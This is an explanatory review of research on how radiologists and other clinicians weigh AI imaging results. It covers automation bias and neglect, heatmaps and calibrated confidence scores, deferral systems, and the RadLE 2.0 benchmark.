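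Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 doubtful images, which the panel could not call either healthy or diseased. When Baltay and colleagues scored students' answers against the collection's labels, seeing the classifier's answer raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on these images and by 2.5 points on the 27 clear ones. On the doubtful images, the classifier moved students towards the collection's labels, which raised their scores even though the panel could not confirm that those labels were right.

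The amount of over-reliance and the type of error also changed. Leaving out the doubtful images reduced over-reliance from 15.6% to 11.4% of decisions, and replacing the labels on the remaining images reduced it to 7.8%. If the doubtful images are instead counted as healthy, pupils agreed with a wrong verdict in 354 of 2,550 decisions (14%), and most of these were false alarms. If they are counted as osteoarthritis, the number rises to 533 (21%), and all of these were missed disease. The same answers from pupils could therefore suggest a risk of unnecessary treatment or a risk of patients being sent home undiagnosed, depending on how the doubtful images are counted.

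Judged by the collection's labels, 15.6% of the pupils' decisions, about 400, count as over-reliance. But pupils changed a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times after seeing the classifier's answer. In the other cases, at least 85% of the total, they had already made the same mistake before seeing it.

The panel's grades also have weaknesses. Before the meeting, its three members agreed only slightly better than chance on the exact grade (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement) and scored 0.38 on whether disease was present. They also tended to give higher grades than those in the collection, which may reflect stricter grading rather than errors in the collection's labels. Baltay and colleagues therefore do not claim that the panel was right and the collection wrong. They ask researchers who measure reliance to report how they built the reference standard, how well its experts agreed and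 how they handled doubtful cases, and to count accepted false alarms separately from accepted misses.

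## How radiologists weigh results they cannot explain

In a working hospital, nobody tells radiologists which of the software's results are wrong, and the software gives no reasons for any of them. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how radiologists coped with this in three departments of a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, they observed for more than 500 hours over ten months and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. They followed 40 radiologists and conducted 33 interviews.

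Each of the three departments used a different neural network tool. The tools had all performed well in published tests and gave no explanation with their results. Radiologists formed their own opinion first and then looked at the tool's result. In every department, the two differed in most cases.

### Lung nodules, mammograms and bone age

Chest radiologists searched CT scans for nodules, small spots in the lung that may be cancer. A CT scan is a stack of thin cross-sections, and hundreds of the small white circles on it may be normal tissue or bone. The software circled each spot it classified as a nodule. It often marked spots the radiologist had not, and regularly left out nodules she had found.

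When the software marked a spot they had not expected, the chest radiologists went back to the scan. They zoomed in on the spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether it continued as a blood vessel would, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One doctor found three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another recognised two unexpected marks as normal bone. When a technical fault kept the results from loading, a third doctor set the case aside and phoned the technician, and only reluctantly finished her report without them.

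Breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients a day, averaging under three minutes per case. Their software placed a star on a suspected mass, a triangle on a suspected calcification (a fleck of calcium) and a plus sign where it found both. It usually marked more areas than the radiologists had, and they would glance at the extra marks and dismiss them as false positives. They also disregarded the software when it didn't mark an area that worried them. One doctor explained that a missing mark was no reason to skip a biopsy. Another described the tool as "just another step for me to do".

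Paediatric radiologists estimated bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity that helps doctors decide whether to give a child growth hormone. They compared an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook's standard images, one for each year of age. The software automatically entered its own estimate in the report, in years and months. The two estimates roughly matched in about a third of cases. In one case where they didn't, a doctor judged a boy to be between 8 and 9, while the software put him closer to 10. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer.

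Published studies had found that the bone-age tool agreed with radiologists on "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of test cases. The two could still often disagree about the exact age, because estimates a year apart can both fall within the normal range. The radiologists at Urbanside worked in whole years and could not see how the software arrived at a figure such as 11 years and 8 months.

### What interrogating a result involves

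Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' checks "AI interrogation practices", meaning the ways an expert relates her own conclusion to the software's. The radiologist first tries to understand why the software gave its result. If she disagrees with it, she then overrules it, accepts it after reconsidering, or combines the two views. The term is slightly misleading because she cannot question the software itself and has to re-examine the patient's images, using the software's mark to decide where to look.

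The other two departments did not do this consistently. Lebovitz and colleagues write that radiologists there either ignored the software or accepted its answer without much reflection, although in nearly all the episodes they recount, the radiologists ignored it.

They suggest three possible reasons for the difference. First, the chest radiologists worried about overlooking nodules and believed that the software found some they would miss, whereas many breast radiologists thought its marks added little. Second, the breast radiologists were under extreme time pressure. Third, a CT scan gives a radiologist much more to check than a single hand X-ray, which looks the same when viewed again. With only three departments, nobody can say which reason mattered most. Seniority and attitudes to AI do not seem to explain the difference, as senior and junior doctors used the tools in similar ways, and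 radiologists in all three departments welcomed new technology.

Interrogation takes time, though Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure how much. They report that the tools added work in all three departments, even on simple cases, because the software gave an opinion on every patient. One chest radiologist thought the extra time was worthwhile. For a breast radiologist with 100 patients a day, one extra minute per patient would add an hour and forty minutes. Managers who buy the software to save time may therefore discourage the checking that makes it useful.

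The researchers did not check anyone's diagnoses against a reference standard. The chest radiologists felt more certain after interrogating a result, but they may not have been right more often. The breast radiologists may have been sensible to dismiss most marks, since most alerts are false when a disease is rare. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the software had not marked, and a colleague then judged the area benign. The software may have been right not to mark it, but this remained uncertain without the patient's long-term outcome.

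More recent interviews suggest that clinicians don't always mind the lack of an explanation. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one expert in medical AI development for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*. The interviewees did not consider the lack of an explanation a significant obstacle in image-based diagnosis, though over-reliance and less critical review of results also came up. This is weaker evidence about behaviour than the observations at Urbanside, because it relies on what people say about their work and some of the 19 had never used such a tool.

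### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists work with and without AI to see how much weight they gave its results. Most participants came from companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group. About 60% had worked with AI in radiology before. The paper first came out in 2023 and has been revised since.

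The software was CheXpert, an academic classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several conditions. Before starting, participants read about its performance, saw its output on 50 example patients, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly.

The radiologists then read chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital records in four conditions: the image alone, with the software's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the software used. For each possible finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

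The researchers divided the participants into three groups. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patient cases, 15 in each condition. The Vietnamese group read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The other 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the software and then again with it.

Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai set the reference standard by assessing every patient with the history available. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

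By this standard, the software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, which means that it gives a randomly chosen image with the finding a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the software's score and a radiologist's estimate would have reached 0.88.

Actual radiologists did not achieve that gain. When they saw the software's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the software's shrank by 18.3%, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly. They also took about 4% longer, or roughly seven seconds on an average reading of 2.8 minutes. Seeing the patient's history did help, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the reference standard by 4%.

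The overall result combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the software when it was confident that a finding was absent, or when they had been unsure on their own. They did worse with it when its probability was in the middle of the range, or when they had already been confident that nothing was there.

### The Bayesian benchmark

The losses are surprising, because someone who reasons perfectly should not do worse on average with more information. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compare radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its simplest form,

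odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the software gives a particular result when the condition is present than when it is absent.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a finding is present, or odds of 1 to 4. If the software then gives a result with a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds become 6 to 4, which is a 60% chance.

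This answer is correct only if the software's evidence is independent of hers, but both opinions come from the same X-ray. If one faint shadow raised both her estimate and the software's score, multiplying by 6 counts that shadow twice. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and half of the evidence is half of the logarithm. If her view already includes half of the software's evidence, the remaining ratio is therefore the square root of 6, or about 2.45. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.61, so the correct probability is about 38%.

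Agarwal and colleagues describe real radiologists with a more flexible version of the rule:

log(odds after) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(odds before).

Here *b* is the weight a radiologist gives the software's evidence and *d* is the weight she gives her own. An ideal reasoner sets both to 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that also accounts for any overlap between the two sources of evidence. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when *b* is larger than *d* and automation neglect when *b* is smaller.

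In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and radiologists treated the software's evidence as independent of their own. Two versions in which they allowed for overlap fitted much worse. The radiologists thus gave the software too little weight and also failed to allow for how much of its evidence they had already taken into account.

If we round *d* to 1, a radiologist with these habits multiplies her odds by 6 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.6, regardless of how much the evidence overlaps.

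| How much of the software's evidence her 20% already includes | Correct answer | Answer if she counts the evidence in full | Answer if she gives it a weight of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 28% |
| Half | 38% | 60% | 28% |
| All | 20% | 60% | 28% |

Her answer of 28% is too low in the first two rows and too high in the third. She would be right only if her view already included about three quarters of the software's evidence.

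A radiologist who ignores the overlap between her own reading and the software's can even adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 20% of patients, she thinks it 70% likely in this one, and the software says 35%. Taken alone, the software's score looks like evidence for the finding because it is above the 20% average, so she raises her estimate. But if the software usually gives a much higher score when radiologists are this suspicious and the finding is present, 35% is evidence against it, and she should lower her estimate.

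Agarwal and colleagues checked this explanation by sorting radiologists' unaided readings into three groups, based on how much the software's evidence should count by itself and how much it should count given the radiologist's view.

| Software's evidence by itself, compared with its value given the radiologist's view | Share of readings | Change in distance from the reference standard when she saw it |
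|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no stronger | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Same direction, but stronger | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

These changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, which is consistent with the flat average. Automation neglect alone could not cause the losses, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still gets closer to the correct answer.

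The explanation depends on several assumptions. The researchers estimated the correct answer for each image by training another model on the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the software's. This assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything that both she and the software drew from the X-ray. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. The treatment effects are more robust, since they held under several other ways of constructing the reference standard, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

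### Whether neglect and over-trust can both be true

Automation neglect is compatible with the experiments in which radiologists followed planted errors. Those experiments measured accuracy on images with wrong advice, whereas *b* is an average over all advice, right and wrong. A radiologist who gives every result about a quarter of its proper weight still moves a little towards each wrong one. Even the ideal reasoner follows some wrong results, because she can't always tell which are wrong.

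A small change in a radiologist's probability estimate may be enough to change her decision. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the follow-up recommendations that the median radiologist treats a false positive as half as bad as a false negative. A radiologist with that preference should recommend follow-up whenever the probability is above one in three. Suppose she starts at 25%, and the software gives a result with a likelihood ratio of 6 that adds nothing to what she has already seen. She should stay at 25% and not recommend follow-up. If she gives the result a weight of 0.26, she moves to about 35% and recommends it. If the evidence had been entirely new to her, she should have moved to 67%, and 35% would have been far too low.

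By the formula, she shows automation neglect both times, because *b* is smaller than *d*. But when the evidence is old, she gives the software more weight than it deserves, which most researchers call automation bias. The same habit can therefore lead a radiologist to rely too little on the software for one image and too much for the next.

The two findings conflict if either is taken as a general description of radiologists. The average participant in the chest X-ray experiment gave the software too little weight, and two of the three departments at Urbanside mostly disregarded theirs, which is evidence against a general tendency to defer to software. Dratsch's radiologists, however, saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and each suggestion was a definite category, which is harder to discount partially than a probability of 40%. These findings don't rule out complacency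 after months of use, since each participant in the chest X-ray experiment read a few hundred images at most.

The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment moved about halfway towards the software's estimate. This figure can't be compared directly with the weight that Agarwal and colleagues found, which is numerically half as large. Rosbach's figure measures distance between percentages, while the other is a weight on the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and neither converts simply into the other.

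### Sending each case to a human or a machine

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital might do better not to ask them to combine it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for airspace opacity when software scores every image first and the score determines who decides: the software alone, a radiologist who does not see the score, or one who does. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the software's at nothing.

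The best policy for dividing cases between software and radiologists depends on the cost of missing a finding. If a miss costs less than $100, the software should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, the policy sends more images to radiologists, until they read 51% of them. Most of those radiologists should not see the software's result. When misses are most expensive, the policy makes fewer costly errors than radiologists who read everything, and saves $4.90 per case in radiologists' time.

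The split reflects where the software and the radiologists each do well. When the software was confident that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who could see its result. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its result. A radiologist who combined evidence correctly should always see the score on the images she reads, so the policy for ideal reasoners would be quite different. Training might therefore make joint work more worthwhile, but participants made these mistakes even after seeing 50 examples.

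The calculation deals with one finding at a time, but a chest X-ray may show several. If the software is confident about the lungs and uncertain about the heart, a radiologist still has to open the image, and the hospital saves less of her time. The policy also assumes that she would read as she did in the experiment. If she knows the rule, she can infer from an image's arrival in her queue that the software was unsure about it, without seeing its score. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a system may change what people expect of their cases, and point to a 2025 working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky on how to design these systems.

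The exact split is also specific to one classifier, which dates from 2019. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), one of the project's two registrations, lists the trial's dates as January to May 2022. A more accurate classifier should take a larger share of the cases. Sending low-scoring mammograms to one reader instead of two follows a similar logic, but a person still sees every image.

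### Differences between radiologists

If radiologists respond differently to software, a single policy may suit few of them. In Agarwal's experiment, 48% of radiologists did better on average with the software. But about half would appear to improve by chance even if the software had no effect on anyone, so we can't conclude much from that figure alone.

Yu and colleagues studied the differences directly in *Nature Medicine* (2024), using data from 140 of the radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks. The software's effect varied substantially between radiologists. One of the senior authors explains in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* that it helped some and hurt others. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not reliably predict who would benefit. Less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more either,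 so a hospital that offered the software only to its weakest readers could not count on better results.

In Dratsch's mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were much better at resisting wrong suggestions. But if they resist correct advice just as firmly, their average accuracy may hardly change.

How well radiologists know their own ability may predict who benefits from the software better than experience does. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the software. This fits the benchmark, since a radiologist who misjudges how good her first estimate is cannot know how far to move from it. To judge it well, she needs to learn what happened to her patients, and the breast radiologists at Urbanside lacked full feedback of that kind.

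## Whether heatmaps and confidence scores help readers catch errors

Some products show a heatmap or a confidence score with each result, which may help a radiologist who cannot question the software decide whether to believe it. Regulators have encouraged such displays. Malcom and Smith note in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review.

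### A biased model with an obvious heatmap

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large test of heatmaps in the medical journal *JAMA*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine short case descriptions with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians judged each cause separately, because a patient can have more than one.

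According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes came without AI, the next six with an AI model's predictions, and the last with advice from a fictional colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap of the X-ray with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered these heatmaps obvious and expected clinicians to notice that something was wrong.

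| What the clinicians saw | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model, heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps therefore undid at most about a fifth of the harm. Healthcare Dive reports a recovery of 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

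The participants were generalists who answered an online survey, and they were younger on average than hospital clinicians. A radiologist might have been quicker to question a pneumonia model that highlighted bone. But generalists also use this kind of software, and these heatmaps were much easier to find fault with than most.

### How a heatmap is computed

One common method is gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM. It works on a convolutional neural network, the usual kind of image classifier, which passes an image through many layers. One of the last layers produces a set of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid, often only 7 by 7 cells, that records how strongly a particular visual pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM combines the maps as follows:

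1. Take the network's score for the verdict in question, such as "pneumonia".
2. For every cell in every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients across each map. This average is the map's weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and replace any negative total with zero.

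For the cell in row *i* and column *j*, this gives

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, sum over all maps of weight × map value at *i*, *j*).

Suppose there are two maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell over the lower left lung, their values are 4 and 3, so the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. In another cell, the values are 1 and 5, so the total is −0.5 and the cell stays blank. The software then stretches the grid over the X-ray and colours it.

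The addition in the fourth step discards the information a reader most needs, which is what the classifier responded to. A map that responds to fluid in the lung and one that responds to a cable across the chest can produce the same colour in the same place, so the reader learns only that something in the lower lung raised the score. If the classifier mistakes clouding from heart failure for pneumonia, the heatmap covers the right spot even though the diagnosis is wrong. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns more generally that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. Heatmaps help even less when the classifier misses a finding, because a "normal" result leaves no abnormality to highlight.

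Equally accurate classifiers can also produce different heatmaps. Hildt describes how Shad and colleagues trained three networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%. They made the heatmaps with another method, LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single image. The highlighted regions overlapped only partly between the three networks.

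Explanations are easier to check when they consist of named facts. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from patients' records, in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Anyone can see why that is unsafe to rely on. A patch of red over a lung doesn't name what the model is using. A developer who looks at thousands of heatmaps may still notice that the red keeps appearing in the wrong place, but a clinician usually sees one heatmap at a time.

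In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists tried three kinds of explanation for software that determines how far a cancer has spread. One of them let radiologists verify individual lesions, but not how the software had used those lesions to determine the stage.

### Experiments in which heatmaps helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for heatmaps. It reports two randomised experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the software's score, and about half also saw a heatmap. In both experiments, the group with heatmaps had higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity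 and specificity.

| | Right verdicts followed | Wrong verdicts followed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 88.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 96.3% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 83.8% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers accepted more of the classifier's correct predictions and fewer of its wrong ones, while the radiologists accepted more of both. Radiologists with and without heatmaps found the same share of lesions, 90.4%, and the improvement with heatmaps came from raising fewer false alarms.

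Senoner and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to experts more often following correct verdicts and overruling wrong ones, but only the factory experiment supports the claim about overruling. There is also little evidence on wrong verdicts, because the software's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five circuit boards and five X-rays.

The factory heatmaps highlighted where a board differed from a faultless one. A worker who looks there can often see whether a component is missing. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow may still not know whether it is a lesion. This could explain why the heatmaps persuaded radiologists without helping them reject errors.

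An earlier experiment, evidently the one in *JAMA*, found a gain of only 1.5 points from adding heatmaps to an accurate model. Senoner and colleagues also suggest that the gain may have been small because participants who had seen the experiment's biased heatmaps trusted the good ones less.

### Explanations that speed up agreement

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated tool called ChestAId, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the tool's diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, to compare with the patient's. Radiologists on the research team prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so they were probably clearer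 than a real classifier's.

When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a comparison image. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw boxes also spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds instead of 23.

The researchers defined "simple trust" as how much a physician's diagnosis agreed with the advice, divided by the time spent considering it. Quick agreement therefore scores high, and quick rejection scores strongly negative. Physicians shown boxes had higher simple trust than those shown comparison images, whether the advice was right or wrong. Yet the physicians shown boxes did not rate the advice as significantly more useful or feel significantly more confident in their diagnoses, so they may not have noticed the effect.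 The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind is better than none.

Written explanations can persuade readers in a similar way. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports an experiment by Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from language models. A better-written rationale made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion, but raised the odds that they would accept an incorrect one by 71%. In one case, a model described the scan in detail but wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. Expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

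### What a calibrated score is

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the condition is really present. Among all images with a score of *s*, a share *s* should have the condition:

P(condition present | score = *s*) = *s*.

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 images one of three scores, and biopsies later settle every case.

| Score shown | Images | Images with cancer | Actual share |
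|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 700 | 14 | 2% |

This classifier ranks the images well, because cancer is more common at each higher score. But its scores are too high by 14.6 percentage points on average. A reader who treats a score of 0.6 as a probability will think cancer is more likely than not, but cancer is present in fewer than one in three images with that score. For similar patients and images, the developer could correct the scores by displaying 0.6, 0.3 and 0.02 instead, without changing the ranking.

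Calibration alone does not make a score useful. Cancer is present in 134 of these 1,000 images, so a classifier that gave every image a score of 0.134 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help the reader judge which patients have cancer. To catch errors, she needs calibrated scores that also differ between the verdicts she should accept and those she should check.

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a poorly calibrated model, though the model writes reports rather than classifying images. It rated its confidence on a scale up to 10. Factual precision, roughly the share of its statements that were correct, was 0.426 for outputs rated 6 or higher and 0.447 for those rated 10, so the top rating indicated little extra precision. After retraining, the figures were 0.471 and 0.642. The retrained model gave its top rating 53 times,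 compared with 1,379 before.

Radiologists have calibration problems too. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) compared the wording of X-ray reports with CT scans of the same patients, and found that calibration varied between radiologists and between diseases. For oedema, or fluid in the lungs, it suggested replacing "present" or "likely" with "may". When a reader compares her own certainty with the software's score, both may therefore be unreliable.

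Evidence that readers make good use of scores is limited. In the larynx experiment, less experienced pathologists followed wrong verdicts despite the low scores on the screen. ChestAId displayed confidence levels between 65% and 94%, but the researchers assigned them at random, so the scores could not have helped anyone spot an error. AuntMinnie reports that readers in Song's experiment interacted more successfully with the language model when its confidence was high, but that may only be because confident suggestions were more often right.

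### Telling readers when to rely on themselves

Some developers replace the score with a simpler message about whether to use the software. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes such a system for screening mammograms, which Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The system sorts the AI's predictions into reliable positive, reliable negative, and uncertain, and radiologists should rely on their own assessment when a prediction is uncertain.

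| | Unassisted reading | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Specificity, positive predictive value and the area under the curve did not differ significantly. Human readers do seem to have taken part, since the comparison includes unassisted reading and Bahl called for "larger reader studies". But Hall gives neither the number of readers nor the number of mammograms, and does not describe how the readers used the zones. (The summary above his article also gives the sensitivity as 93%.)

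The negative predictive values imply that cancer was far more common in the test than in ordinary screening. Without help, readers missed a cancer in a third of the mammograms they called normal. If specificity was between 70% and 90%, roughly half of all the mammograms must have shown cancer, compared with well under 1% in a screening programme. The zones may need different boundaries in screening, and readers who expect almost every image to be normal may respond to them differently.

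Calculations from separate human and AI readings also favour this approach. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023), a model read chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury, and passed a case to physicians when its confidence was low. This combination was more accurate than the model or the physicians alone. Like Agarwal's policy for dividing cases, the calculation assumes that physicians judge a case passed to them by the model just as they would without it.

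In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians, again with cases of respiratory failure. After three cases without AI, one group saw all of the model's predictions, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of any prediction the researchers knew to be wrong. To imitate an imperfect system, the researchers also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

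| Treatment decisions where the model was wrong or withheld its prediction | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positive rate (unneeded treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negative rate (needed treatment left out) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatment, but just as many patients went without treatment they needed as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Clinicians may have read the message about a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had ticked a box beforehand to confirm that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on screen may have drawn their attention to the other diseases.

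Withholding fully restored the accuracy of the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before, while the others recovered only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the study was too small to compare subgroups formally. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so that experience may not explain the difference. The study's main result still matters for the mammography system, whose "uncertain" zone gives radiologists a similar message. If some of them take "uncertain" to mean "probably normal", they could miss cancers they would have found alone.

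### Scoring accuracy and confidence together

General-purpose AI models, including the chatbots patients now upload their scans to, can also report how confident they are. The second version of Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE 2.0), released in July 2026 by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests whether that confidence is reliable. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models were given 200 cases and answered each with either a diagnosis and a confidence level from 0 to 4, or "I don't know". A correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero.

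Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate and Muse Spark 1.1 was best at passing cases to a human. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

Model accuracy has improved quickly. On the first version of the test, radiologists were right on 83% of cases and the best model on about 30%. Two months after the test's release, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainees. On RadLE 2.0, the strongest models come close to radiologists on accuracy alone, which means much of the remaining gap comes from confident mistakes. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) explains that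 the first version consisted of deliberately difficult cases, so its percentages do not describe routine X-rays.

An answer given at full confidence gains 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, so it earns 10 × (2*p* − 1) points on average, where *p* is the probability that it is right. A model that answers every case at full confidence and is right 40% of the time scores −400 in total, which is worse than it would score by always answering "I don't know".

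The rule tests finer calibration less well. If gains and losses are equal at every confidence level, a model scores best by reporting full confidence whenever *p* is above one half, whether it is 60% or 95%. The Brier score, a common alternative, avoids this problem. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), and a model gets the lowest average score by reporting the true probability.

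RadLE 2.0 compares models with radiologists who work separately. A model with a good score might give a reader useful warnings, but the test does not measure whether she would act on them.

### Separating better calibration from more trust

Clinicians' opinions of a display are weak evidence that it works. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased perceived trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. More trust helps only if clinicians trusted the software too little before.

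A better test compares how often readers follow the classifier when it is right with how often they follow it when it is wrong. A display that only raises or lowers trust moves both rates in the same direction, while one that helps readers judge when to trust the classifier widens the gap between them. In Senoner's experiments, heatmaps widened the gap from 79.9 to 95.5 percentage points for factory workers, but only from 30.1 to 32.9 for radiologists.

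Overall accuracy can hide this difference. For a yes-or-no question, where *a* is the share of verdicts that are right,

reader's accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

The software in the radiologists' experiment was right on 90% of the X-rays, and at that rate the change in their behaviour raises accuracy by about eight points, from 71% to 79%. On images where the software is right only half the time, the same change would add little more than one point. A hospital that tested the heatmap only on ordinary cases would see a clear benefit and might not learn how little it helps on difficult ones.

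A convincing experiment would therefore need many wrong verdicts, preferably real ones, and would report *r* and *w* separately for missed findings and false alarms. It would include readers with no AI and readers who see the verdict without the display. It could also give some readers a heatmap from a different patient's X-ray, or confidence scores in shuffled order. If these readers followed the software as often as readers with the genuine display, and caught at least as many of its errors, any effect of the display on their decisions would not come from the information in it.

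## Breast screening from early detection software to the trials of the 2020s

American radiologists have used software to help them read screening mammograms since 1998, when the Food and Drug Administration first approved computer-aided detection (CAD). CAD software marks patterns on a mammogram that might be cancer. Manufacturers intended the radiologist to read the images without the marks, then turn the marks on and look again at any marked spot she had passed over. A mark could therefore lead her to recall a woman she would otherwise have sent home, but the absence of a mark should never have changed her mind about a spot that already worried her.

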